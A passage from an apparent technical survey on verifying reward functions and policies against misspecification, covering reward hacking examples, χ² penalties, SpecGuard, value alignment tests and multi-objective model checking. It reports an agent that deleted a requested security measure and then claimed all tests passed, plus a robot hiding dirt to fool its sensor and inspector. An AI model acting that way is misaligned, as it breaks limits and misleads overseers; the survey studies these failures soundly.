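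Their lower bound on the true reward, which the previous section applied to the robot, can also guide training. The proof scales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the specified one, where r is their correlation. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under a new policy is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), where χ² again measures the change in visits to states and actions. Designers can therefore maximise the specified reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². If the lower bound on the improvement is above 0, the true reward has improved too.

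For the robot, the bound never rises above 0. Any policy with a higher specified reward than the base policy has a lower true reward, so a valid lower bound on its improvement in true reward must be negative. Maximising the bound therefore leaves the robot with its base policy, which avoids the damage but brings no benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen even when some policy would improve both rewards.

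Their experiments were more encouraging. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and insulin values in thousands. In this version of the insulin simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health and the specified reward puts weight on the cost of insulin.

| Simulator | Base policy | Specified reward alone | With χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
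|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three simulators and recovered most of the possible improvement in two. But these figures are for the best penalty strength the team tried, and designers who can't measure the true reward would not know which strength that was.

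The penalty has to apply to the states a policy visits as well as its choices in each state. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only changes in the choices, the insulin policy did slightly worse than the base policy. Giving a little less insulin each time is a small change in each choice, but it gradually moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

### Treating means as ends

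A small error can do the most damage in a state that good policies pass through briefly and a bad policy can occupy forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. From a common state, the action "move" reaches an instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves the system where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" leads to the terminal goal, after which the system returns to the common state. The action "stay" leaves the system where it is, whether in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

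The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number M at the terminal goal. People want the system to pass through the instrumental goal only because it leads to the terminal one. The specified reward is correct in two states, but it assigns M/20 to the instrumental goal. With ε = 0.01 and M = 200, the long-run averages per step are:

| Policy | Specified reward | True reward | Gap |
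|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 2.06 | 1.95 | 0.11 |
| Move, then stay at the instrumental goal | 10 | −1 | 11 |

A system that always moves spends about 1% of its time at the instrumental goal, so an observer would measure an average gap of only 0.11. Choosing the policy with the highest specified reward raises the gap to 11 and gives the lowest true reward of any policy. A model checker would correctly confirm that the selected policy has a long-run average specified reward of at least 10.

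An even smaller error would reverse the choice. Staying scores higher than moving whenever the specified reward at the instrumental goal exceeds εM / (1 + ε), which is about 1.98 here, so an overstatement of 3 is enough in a model whose largest reward is 200. The result depends on how rarely the system can reach the terminal goal. If ε were 1/15, the threshold would be 12.5, and a reward of 10 at the instrumental goal would not reverse the choice.

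Designers can introduce such an error when they reward progress to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping avoids it because, without discounting, a system that stays in one state gains and loses the same potential at each step. Learning a reward from people's choices can also introduce the error. People may prefer a step because of where it leads, while the usual learning method treats their choice as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps this way, the method learns each state's future prospects as if they were its reward. In the example with ε = 0.01, the resulting policy stays at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.01.

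In the three-state example, the states with high reward are hard to revisit, and the system can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. These two conditions could occur together elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to use a ladder to get a key. In that experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They leave a general theorem for more complex environments to future work.

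### Verifying the policy after selecting it

Selecting a policy first and verifying it afterwards is sound for the specified reward. If designers estimated the rewards of 1,000 policies from simulated runs, the highest estimate would probably be too high, because lucky runs help a policy rank first. A model checker accounts for every possible run, so luck can't inflate its result, however many candidates the policy has beaten. If the model is right, the verified bound is as valid for the selected policy as for any other.

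To estimate the true reward, the designers must subtract the gap from the verified value, but they learn nothing new about the gap by verifying the specified reward. In the example with 1,000 candidates, they would subtract the average gap of 0.002 from the verified value of 2 and expect a true reward of 1.998, but the true reward is actually 0.

A higher verified bound on the specified reward can mean that the true reward is lower. Under the discounted rewards, a proof that the robot's specified reward is at least 8.9 implies that its true reward is at most 1, when the maximum possible is 8.18. Designers who replaced a policy verified at 8.2 with one verified at 8.9 would have made the robot much worse.

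To restore the link, the designers need a limit on the gap that applies to the selected policy. A limit that holds for all policies is enough, because it covers whichever one they select. Computing the gap reward on the selected policy's own Markov chain is also enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as a way to obtain a policy, then validating that policy before deploying it. For the robot, validation would mean looking under the rug after the selected policy has run.

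Even if the selected policy passes inspection, that is weak evidence that the reward is right. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The best policy goes to A under either reward, so its behaviour looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy optimised for the learned reward goes to C, the worst of the three. The designers would have to inspect the new policy as well.

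Repeated inspection can also become part of the selection. Suppose the designers reject every policy that leaves dirt under the rug and install the highest-scoring one that passes. A candidate that pushes the dirt behind a cupboard, where the sensor doesn't detect it and the inspector doesn't look, can pass the inspection and score higher than the candidates that clean.

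## Checking the reward specification itself

Inspecting a policy can reveal a bad reward, but only after someone has used that reward to select the policy. Designers can also check the reward beforehand against other statements they are willing to assert, such as a rule about when the reward should be negative or a preference between two outcomes.

### Rules for a reward function

A reward function for a complex task can have many interacting terms, which makes mistakes hard to spot by reading. *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) proposes writing the function as a set of automata, usually one for each goal. Each automaton is a diagram of states with rules for moving between them, and each state has a formula for the reward the system earns there. The designers also write requirements in temporal logic. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, then searches every combination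 of states and inputs. If a requirement fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample, and the designers correct the reward. Once every requirement holds, the automata become a monitor that runs alongside the learning system and issues its rewards.

Mallozzi and colleagues tried this on a simulated racing car. Its goals included staying in the middle of the road, driving at 100 km/h on straight stretches and avoiding damage. The model had six automata with 21 states in total, and the team replaced continuous signals such as speed with a finite range of values. One requirement was

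AG( straight road and target speed − speed > 10 ⇒ speed reward < 0 ),

where AG means "in every state of every run". In words, the team described this as a negative reward for any deviation of more than 10 km/h. But the formula covers only cars that are too slow, so a reward that paid a bonus for driving at 150 km/h would satisfy it.

The other requirement they published is that an undamaged car in the middle of a straight road, close to its target speed, must have a positive total reward. As written, however, its condition requires both a speed error below 10 and a speed more than 10 below the target. If both refer to the same difference, no car can meet the condition, and the requirement is true for every possible reward. Designers can catch this kind of mistake by using the model checker to test whether any reachable state satisfies the condition.

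The team reports that verification helped them fix bugs in their reward functions before training, but does not describe the bugs, so it is hard to judge which errors the method catches in practice.

Another experiment compared the new reward with a published one based on speed and position. Without other cars on the track, the car learned to complete 20 laps in an average of 2.1 hours with the new reward and 3.4 hours with the published one. It was in the centre of the road 83.6% of the time with the new reward, compared with 60.9%. With other cars present, the car still learned slightly faster with the new reward but was stuck more often, 37.2% of the time compared with 29.7%. The new reward contains much more information about driving, which could explain the faster learning, so the result is only weak evidence that verification improved the reward.

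Both published requirements concern the reward at a single moment. For example, designers might require a negative reward for every collision. The earlier driving reward, with up to 100 points for distance and a penalty of 20 for a collision, meets this requirement but still ranks crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. To find this mistake, the designers have to check the total reward for a whole trip.

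### Two driving tests as reward queries

Knox and colleagues calculated such totals by hand for published driving rewards. A model checker can run both of their tests on a small model:

```
mdp

const double p;         // probability of a safe trip
const double penalty;   // points lost in a collision

module car
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 = start, 1 = arrived, 2 = crashed, 3 = parked
  [drive] s=0 -> p : (s'=1) + 1-p : (s'=2);
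  [park]  s=0 -> 1 : (s'=3);
  [stay]  s>0 -> 1 : (s'=s);
endmodule

rewards "score"
  s=1 : 100;
  s=2 : 50-penalty;
endrewards
```

One test checks whether the reward matches a preference nearly everyone shares, that a car should stay parked if it would otherwise crash. With p set to 0, driving always ends in a crash, and a parked car scores 0. The property `R{"score"}<=0 [ I=1 ]` is therefore true only if a crash scores no more than staying parked. It is false for a penalty of 20, where a crash scores 30, and true for a penalty of 150, where a crash scores −100.

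The same property, with a different p, tests the tolerated crash rate. Suppose the designers would keep a car off the road if it crashed on one trip in 1,000. With p set to 0.999, the property should again be true, because driving should score no more than parking. But with a penalty of 150, the expected score for driving is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 100 = 99.8, so the property is false. It becomes true only if the penalty is at least 99,950.

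A reward with terms for speed or lane position would need a larger model that includes those quantities. Either way, the designers have to supply the preference and the tolerated crash rate themselves.

### Testing a reward against a person's values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied in *Value Alignment Verification* how few questions a person needs to ask to find out whether a robot acts well by the person's standards. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under the person's reward function. It is ε-aligned if its expected reward is within ε of that maximum from every state. The robot's reward function may differ from the person's, as long as it leads to equally good behaviour.

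The main result assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it only chooses actions that are optimal for its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features of a state. Under these assumptions, any of four kinds of query can establish exact alignment.

| What the person can ask for | Queries needed with k features |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| The robot's reward in chosen states | At most k |
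| The robot's expected values for states and actions | At most k × (d + 1), where d is the largest number of possible next states |
| The robot's preference between two runs | Grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required |

The person first works out which actions are best under their own reward. For every state, the robot's weights must give each best action a higher expected value than each worse action, assuming the robot follows the person's best policy afterwards. A robot that meets all these conditions is aligned. A robot that fails one may still be aligned if the person considers several actions equally good and the robot always picks one of them.

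Designers can apply the test to a specified reward by treating it as the robot's reward and the true reward as the person's. For the cleaning robot, let the two features be whether it is in "binned" and whether it is in "covered". The true reward has weights 1 and 0, and the specified reward has weights u and v. With a discount factor of 0.9, always cleaning earns 8.18u and covering earns 9v. The robot has a choice only in "dirty", so the whole test is

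8.18u > 9v.

The sensor's reward has u = v = 1 and fails. A reward with u = 1 and v = 0.5 gives half credit for hidden dirt, but it passes because a robot that maximises it always cleans.

That pass applies only to this environment. If cleaning succeeded with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, always cleaning would earn 3.10 under the same reward and covering would earn 4.5, so the robot would cover the dirt.

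The person doesn't have to see the weights. They could ask whether the robot prefers a run where it bins the dirt on the second attempt to one where it covers the dirt immediately. If the answer is yes, then 8.1u > 9v, which guarantees a pass for any positive u.

#### Error rates

If the person can only watch a robot's actions and knows nothing else about its policy, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. For example, a robot that covers dirt instead of cleaning it 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of cleaning 20 times in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several rules for choosing informative states in which to query the robot's action. By design, these tests never fail an aligned robot, but they can pass a misaligned one, and they sometimes did in randomly generated gridworlds. The tests based on weights and preferences made no errors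 there.

The team also built tests for a driving simulator, where the tester had no explicit reward function. A program first learned the tester's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of trajectories, then selected some of those comparisons as the test. With a simulated tester, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one used only six questions.

In a pilot study, the researchers supplied real preferences themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for a test set with roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards, on which guessing would score about 50%. The 72% is uncertain because they labelled a reward as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable, which they acknowledge could miss bad behaviour in other states. Increasing ε raised accuracy at first, because the test dropped questions with noisy answers and failed fewer aligned rewards. Beyond an ε of about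 1, accuracy fell as more misaligned rewards passed.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and true reward. In each one, the robot can either stay put or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Its choices at two odds bound how much it values each state. With a small ε, this test would reject the reward that gives half credit for hidden dirt. But the person must control all the transitions and see the robot's whole policy, which is realistic mainly in simulation.

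### What the user expected

A person may not have a reward in mind. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts instead from the behaviour a user expects. An expectation sets a bound on how often the system visits certain states. For example, the cleaning robot's owner may expect it to reach "binned" and never enter "covered". The user writes a reward that would produce this behaviour in the environment as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real environment violates an expectation.

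Suppose the owner does not know about the rug. In the environment they imagine, cleaning is the only way to clear the sensor, so the sensor's reward produces the behavior they expect. In the real environment, which has the rug, the same reward leads the robot to cover the dirt with it. This happens because the owner was wrong about what the robot could do, not because they valued hidden dirt.

Under this definition, a reward that works in reality may look wrong to the user. In an example from the paper, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and a supervisor has confused the two. Any reward that makes the system press the correct switch would, in the supervisor's mind, send it to the unsafe state. No single reward works both in reality and in the supervisor's mind, so Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that searching for the one true reward is the wrong approach in such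 cases.

Their algorithm takes the written reward, a model of the real environment and a model of the user's beliefs. It works as follows:

1. In the user's model, find every state that all optimal policies visit. These are possible goals.
2. Find every state that no optimal policy visits. These are possible forbidden states.
3. In the real environment, look for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possible forbidden states.
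4. If there is none, ask the user about the states that cause the conflict, such as "do I need to avoid s?", and search again with the answers.

For the robot whose owner does not know about the rug, "dirty" and "binned" are possible goals and "covered" is possibly forbidden. Always cleaning achieves both goals and avoids "covered" in the real environment, so the algorithm selects that policy without asking anything. If the robot could not actually reach the bin, the algorithm would have to ask whether reaching it was necessary.

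In five kinds of gridworld with up to 144 cells, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of the grid. The slowest group of grids took an average of 225 seconds. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared the algorithm with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. That method's policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

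Their method guarantees no violations, but only under favourable assumptions. The algorithm had an exact model of the user's beliefs, and a program that knew the correct expectations answered its questions. In practice, people can misunderstand a question about a state, and their beliefs about a system are rarely available as a model. The definition also leaves out coding errors, where the reward in the file differs from the one the user intended. Requirements like those checked in UPPAAL could catch some of these errors.

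### Tests that contradict the task

OpenAI's engineers found that the tests that decide a coding agent's reward sometimes reject correct programs. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to prove that a task has such a fault before an agent attempts it. They call a task conflicted if no program can both satisfy its description and pass its tests. For example, a task is conflicted if its description asks for a function that returns the absolute value of a number, but a test requires the result −3 for the input −3, where the description requires 3.

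An agent that tries to pass such a test may do damage. In one case from the paper, an agent working on a task with a corrupted test deleted a security measure that the description had asked it to preserve, then reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard first has a language model read the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and write a formal specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The model then translates the tests into Lean and finally links them to the specification so that both refer to the same inputs and outputs. If the specification and the translated tests contradict each other, Lean's proof checker can confirm this without relying on the model, much as a certificate lets a simple program confirm an expected reward. But the proof covers only the Lean versions, which may misrepresent the original description or tests.

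The team altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol, both in SpecGuard and as a judge that simply gave its opinion of each task five times, with the majority opinion taken as its answer.

| Method | Conflicts found | Conflicts missed | No conclusion | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
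| Model as judge | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than the judge. It also missed fewer, because it often reached no conclusion, whereas the judge always gave a verdict. Treating inconclusive tasks as suspect would catch about 92% of the conflicts but hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. SpecGuard's advantage is that it proved most of the conflicts it found, giving Lean certificates for 51.1% of all the altered tasks. With Claude Fable 5, it found 72.8% of the conflicts, the highest share for any model, but no model produced certificates for more than 51.1% of the altered tasks.

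Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak, and six spurious, so a valid proof did not always mean the task was broken. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts and found that the connection between the two translations caused 69% of them and proof checking caused none.

SpecGuard found nine of 22 real conflicts from public software projects and proved eight of those nine. It wrongly cleared one task and reached no conclusion on the other twelve. Its 41% success rate is lower than the 57% for the same model on altered tasks, although the sample is small. Designers who test a check on planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it works.

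Proving a conflict also identifies only one kind of bad test, the kind that no correct program can pass. SpecGuard does not establish that every passing program is correct, so a lookup table of expected answers can still pass a consistent but incomplete set of tests. The cleaning robot has the same problem. The instruction "put the dirt in the bin" doesn't contradict the sensor's reward, because always cleaning satisfies both. A search for contradictions would find nothing wrong, even though covering scores higher.

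### The regress argument

All these methods compare the reward with another statement that people wrote or answered. If that statement is wrong, a bad reward can pass. Designers can check the statement only against another that might also be wrong, so no chain of such checks can prove that a reward matches what they want. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the related point that training with reward models, preference data or written principles shifts the problem to the specification, which may itself fail to capture what people intend.

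| Method | What it compares the reward with | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mallozzi and colleagues | Written requirements | A requirement that applies to no state |
| The two driving tests | A preference and a tolerated crash rate | A tolerated rate that is far too high |
| Brown and colleagues | A person's reward or preferences | A preference for a room that only looks clean |
| Mechergui and Sreedharan | A model of the user's beliefs, and the user's answers | A wrong answer about a forbidden state |
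| Biyani and Dvijotham | A description of the task | A description that asks for the wrong behaviour |

The regress argument rules out a final proof, but a check can catch mistakes without being final. A requirement can be much simpler than the reward it tests. People who disagree about how much delay is worth one fewer lane change can still agree that a crash is worse than staying parked. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested failed that single requirement.

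How much a check helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the reward's. Suppose a reward is wrong with probability 0.2, and a requirement misses a wrong reward with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, an undetected error remains with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. But suppose half of all errors come from a misunderstanding that the author of the requirement shares, and the requirement always misses these. The probability of an undetected error is then

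0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.11.

Further requirements based on the same misunderstanding can't reduce this below 0.1, however many the designers add.

When a reward and a requirement share an error, the cause is often a measurement they both rely on. If the robot's designers require a positive reward whenever the sensor reads clear, a reward based on that sensor passes. It would fail a requirement that covering the mess must not score higher than always cleaning. But a designer can write this requirement only if someone has thought of the rug and the model has a state for a covered mess. Without that state, no requirement written in terms of the model's states can distinguish covering from cleaning, and neither can the reward.

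Shared beliefs have a similar effect. An owner who doesn't know about the rug will probably omit it from both the reward and the requirements. Asking someone who knows the room would help more than asking the owner for another rule. In SpecGuard, hiding the tests from the model that writes the specification prevents it from copying errors in the tests. But the same language model performs all three roles, so it could misread an ambiguous phrase the same way each time.

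A failed check shows only that the two statements disagree. The requirement may be wrong, as with SpecGuard's false alarms. Biyani and Dvijotham resolve the disagreement by treating the description as authoritative, which works when someone has changed the tests carelessly or maliciously, but not when the description is mistaken. The disagreement is still useful because it gives the designers a specific case to discuss.

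### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees that others can check. Their design combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. An MDP, an expected-reward property and a model checker that produces certificates are a small example of this design. The guarantee is relative to both the model and the specification. As one use, they suggest proving that each sequence sent to a DNA or RNA synthesis machine has a risk of harmful use below a conservative bound.

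Critics doubt that such proofs can cover important physical outcomes. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proofs covered only errors in the software and did not guarantee a successful landing. The critics argue that predicting whether an arbitrary synthesized DNA sequence could harm people would require detailed measurements of the human body and a model of it far beyond current biology. Harm can also be hard to specify. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. Even with a correct proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

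Defenders reply that these objections target the most ambitious version of the proposal. Designers could instead prove that a machine cannot synthesise particular known pathogens, which requires no simulation of a human body. This answers the objection about modelling, but the specification is easier to verify because it leaves out unknown pathogens, so a machine could meet it and still produce something dangerous. The machine's hardware would also still need inspection. Such a proof can rule out specific failures, but it can't show that the machine will do no harm.

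#### Fixed specifications

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed formal statement of human values is enough for highly capable, autonomous systems. Data about what people choose does not determine what they ought to choose. Some values conflict without a common scale for weighing them, but a single reward has to assign each outcome a number. A system can also change the world so much that the terms of its specification no longer mean what they did. For example, "consent" may originally mean that a user approves an action, but that approval means less if the system has learned to win the user's trust.

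According to Spizzirri, attempts to solve one of these problems tend to run into another. For example, designers can keep conflicting values separate, but the system must still rank those values somehow to choose an action. Spizzirri claims only that the known solutions undermine one another, and leaves open whether a better one exists. The argument is about specifications that nobody revises, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded, task-specific tools that people monitor.

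A reward can stop measuring the intended goal when the environment changes. For example, if the cleaning robot's owner buys a rug after writing the reward, "no dirt in view" stops being a good measure of cleaning, because the robot can hide dirt under the rug. A bound verified for the room without the rug doesn't apply once the rug is there. The owner has to notice that the rug matters before they can add it to the model, revise the reward and run the model checker again.

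#### Unrestricted programs and finite models

Other arguments concern the limits of verification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases one such argument on Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a verifier could always decide whether a program ever gives a harmful output. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q silently and then gives a harmful output. The new program gives a harmful output exactly when Q stops, so the verifier could be used to decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

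This result rules out a method that works for every program, but a verifier can still succeed on a particular program or on every member of a restricted class, such as finite MDPs. Linear programming can find a finite MDP's exact expected reward in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of states and transitions, although in practice there can be too many of them.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers finite systems. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. An algorithm can look for a counterexample of each size in turn, but if none exists, the search may never end. An algorithm can always decide whether a statement is true in one given finite structure, though the worst case may take impractically long. Designers who verify a protocol for ten devices have not verified it for eleven, and they can't count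 on an algorithm to verify every protocol they might write for every number of devices.

Großmann similarly cites results showing that even simple properties of a common type of neural network are NP-complete to verify, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Großmann acknowledges that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. COOL-MC avoids much of the difficulty because it covers only the states that a policy can reach in a finite model, whereas a proof about the network itself might have to cover every possible input.

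Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. If the changed policy still operates in a known finite MDP, designers can verify it again before using it, as Gross did after a language model edited the taxi policy's weights. They can't do so if the system changes without their knowledge or acquires abilities that the MDP omits.

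None of these theorems concerns whether the specification is right, and a correct reward would not make an unrestricted program any easier to verify.

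## Verifying a policy against several candidate objectives

Designers who can't prove that a reward is right may still be able to name a set of rewards that contains the right one. The cleaning robot's designers, for example, may agree that dirt in the bin is worth 1 but disagree about whether dirt under the rug is worth nothing, as much as binned dirt, or something in between. Each view corresponds to a reward of 1 in "binned" and w in "covered", with w between 0 and 1. The robot's model file already contains both extremes, as "true_reward" (w = 0) and "specified" (w = 1). Despite its name, "true_reward" may not be the right reward, because nobody knows yet which w is right.

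| Policy | Expected reward over three steps | At w = 0 | At w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Clean once, then cover any remaining dirt | 1 + 0.5w | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cover immediately | 2w | 0 | 2 |

Always cleaning is best for w below 1/2, cleaning once and then covering is best between 1/2 and 2/3, and covering immediately is best above 2/3. Until the designers settle on w, they can't tell which policy is best, but they can prove that always cleaning earns at least 1.25 for every w. No policy can guarantee more, because no policy earns more than 1.25 at w = 0.

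### Why checking the corners is enough

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known reward structures, w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, and the weights lie in a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. An interval is a polytope with two corners. For a fixed policy, let Vᵢ be the expected reward under Rᵢ, and assume each Vᵢ is finite.

1. Means add up, so the policy's value is w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ.
2. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners.
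3. The policy's value at any point is therefore the same weighted average of its values at the corners.
4. An average can't be below the smallest of the numbers averaged, so a policy that earns at least b at every corner earns at least b throughout the polytope.

For example, w = 0.3 is an average of 0 and 1 with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Cleaning once and then covering therefore earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15, which matches the formula in the table. The same argument works for upper bounds, with the largest corner value in place of the smallest.

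Checking the corners of the polytope also works for bounds on all policies. If every policy meets a bound at every corner, every policy meets it throughout the polytope. For the robot, the minimum over policies is 0 at w = 0 and 1.25 at w = 1, so the best lower bound for all policies is 0. If the software blocks "cover" at the first step, the minima become 1 and 1.25, and two runs of the model checker prove that every remaining policy earns at least 1 for every w from 0 to 1.

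The argument fails for claims that some policy meets a bound, if each corner may have a different policy. Suppose the designers value binned dirt at u and hidden dirt at 1 − u, with u between 0 and 1. Always cleaning earns 1.25 at u = 1, and covering immediately earns 2 at u = 0. But at u = 0.6, no policy earns more than 0.8.

Twenty weights with independent ranges give a polytope with 2²⁰ corners, more than a million. For a fixed policy, the designers can compute V₁ to V₂₀ in 20 runs and use a linear program to find the worst weights without checking every corner. If all the rewards are also non-negative, the worst corner for a lower bound is the one with every weight at its minimum, whichever policy the robot follows.

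### Several bounds for one policy

To guarantee b for every weighting, a policy has to earn at least b at each corner. Finding such a policy is a problem in multi-objective model checking, which asks whether one policy can meet several bounds at once. In PRISM's notation, the robot's query is

`multi(R{"true_reward"}>=1.25 [ C<=3 ], R{"specified"}>=1.25 [ C<=3 ])`

and the answer is true, because of always cleaning.

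Designers can also require different values at the two corners. A robot that cleans once, then covers any remaining dirt with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans again, earns 1.1 at w = 0 and 1.4 at w = 1. This policy lies on the trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, which contains the policies whose value at one corner can't be raised without lowering the value at the other. The curve runs from (1.25, 1.25) through (1, 1.5) to (0, 2). On the first stretch, the robot gains one unit at w = 1 for each unit it gives up at w = 0. On the second, it gains only half a unit, so designers who doubt that hidden dirt is worth anything have little reason to move past (1, 1.5).

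*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) reduces maximising a positive weighted sum of objectives to maximising a single expected reward, which value iteration or policy iteration can do. Each choice of weights yields one point on the curve and a line that no policy can cross. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) uses such lines to show that a combination of bounds is impossible. Suppose the robot's designers require at least 1.2 at w = 0 and 1.5 at w = 1. With equal weights, these bounds add up to 2.7, but no policy's two values add up to more than 2.5, so every policy misses at least one bound.

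#### Certificates and witnesses

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) presents certificates for two kinds of answer. If some policy meets all the bounds, the certificate lists how often that policy takes each action in each state. If every policy meets at least one of several bounds, the certificate contains a weight for each objective and a number for each state. In both cases, the checker only has to test linear inequalities. A policy alone would be less convenient to check, because the checker would first have to compute its probabilities.

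Their certificates cover probabilities of reaching or staying in sets of states, and long-run averages, but not rewards accumulated over a fixed period. For example, suppose the designers require the robot's long-run average reward to be at least 0.9 at both corners. In the certificate, the robot takes "clean" twice on average and then spends all its time in "binned". A reader can check this by following the flow through the model. The robot starts in "dirty" once and returns there after half of its two attempts, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 attempts. It enters "binned" 0.5 × 2 = 1 time. Both rewards are 1 in "binned", so both averages are 1.

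Baier and colleagues also compute witnesses, which help people see why a result holds. One kind is a policy that meets the bounds. Another is a subsystem, a part of the model that is enough by itself to prove a lower bound. They redirect every transition out of the subsystem to a state with the lowest possible reward, so restoring the rest of the model can't violate the bound.

In experiments on models with up to 14,727 states, solving the linear programs took less than two seconds on average for every group of queries. Building the programs took longer, up to 72 seconds. Storm answered most of the queries in under 0.1 seconds, but without producing certificates. Small subsystems were much harder to find, and many searches reached the five-minute limit. For one query on the largest model, the best subsystem found before the limit had 0.6% of the states. For other queries, the smallest subsystem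 was the whole model, which doesn't help explain the result.

### Unknown quantities in the model

Designers can use parameter synthesis, which leaves w as a symbol and finds the values that satisfy a property. For the policy that cleans once and then covers, the property "the expected reward over three steps is at least 1.2" holds exactly when 1 + 0.5w ≥ 1.2, which simplifies to w ≥ 0.4. To decide whether this policy is acceptable, the designers only have to agree on whether hidden dirt is worth at least 0.4.

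Unknown transition probabilities are harder to handle than unknown reward weights, because a policy's value need not be linear in them. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, use the example of tossing a biased coin twice and getting heads, then tails. If heads has probability x, this sequence has probability x(1 − x). When x can range from 0.3 to 0.6, the sequence's probability is 0.21 at x = 0.3, 0.24 at x = 0.6 and 0.25 at x = 0.5. An upper bound of 0.245 therefore holds at both endpoints but fails at x = 0.5.

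Their method, parameter lifting, lets the unknown probability take a different value in each state and then replaces it with a choice between its two extremes. The resulting MDP has no unknowns, and its minimum and maximum enclose all the values of the original chain. For the coin, the maximum is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, because the method allows the coin to favour heads on the first toss and tails on the second. This is too high to prove that the true probability never exceeds 0.3. If the designers split the range of x into four equal parts and repeat the calculation, the highest maximum is about 0.289, which proves the bound. If the original model is already an MDP, the method produces a game between the policy and the unknown values.

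Quatmann and colleagues extend the method to expected rewards, provided that the run reaches the target with probability 1 for all values of the unknowns. Rewards on transitions can also contain unknowns, but not the same ones that appear in the probabilities. For a model with 45 million states and two unknowns, the method classified 95% of the possible values in 49 minutes. Running time depended more on the number of unknowns than on the number of states. For an expected-reward property of a communication protocol with 20,744 states, the analysis took 8 seconds with two unknowns and exceeded the one-hour limit with four.

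### Worst-case value or regret

A policy with the best worst-case value can be a poor choice under most of the candidate rewards. Suppose policy X earns 0.1 under one candidate reward and 1 under another, while policy Y earns 0 and 10. The worst-case rule selects X, giving up 9 units under the second candidate to gain 0.1 under the first.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, under each candidate. The largest of these is the policy's maximum regret, which a minimax-regret policy makes as small as possible. In the example, the maximum regret is 9 for X and 0.1 for Y. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any candidate.

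| Robot's policy | Worst-case value | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
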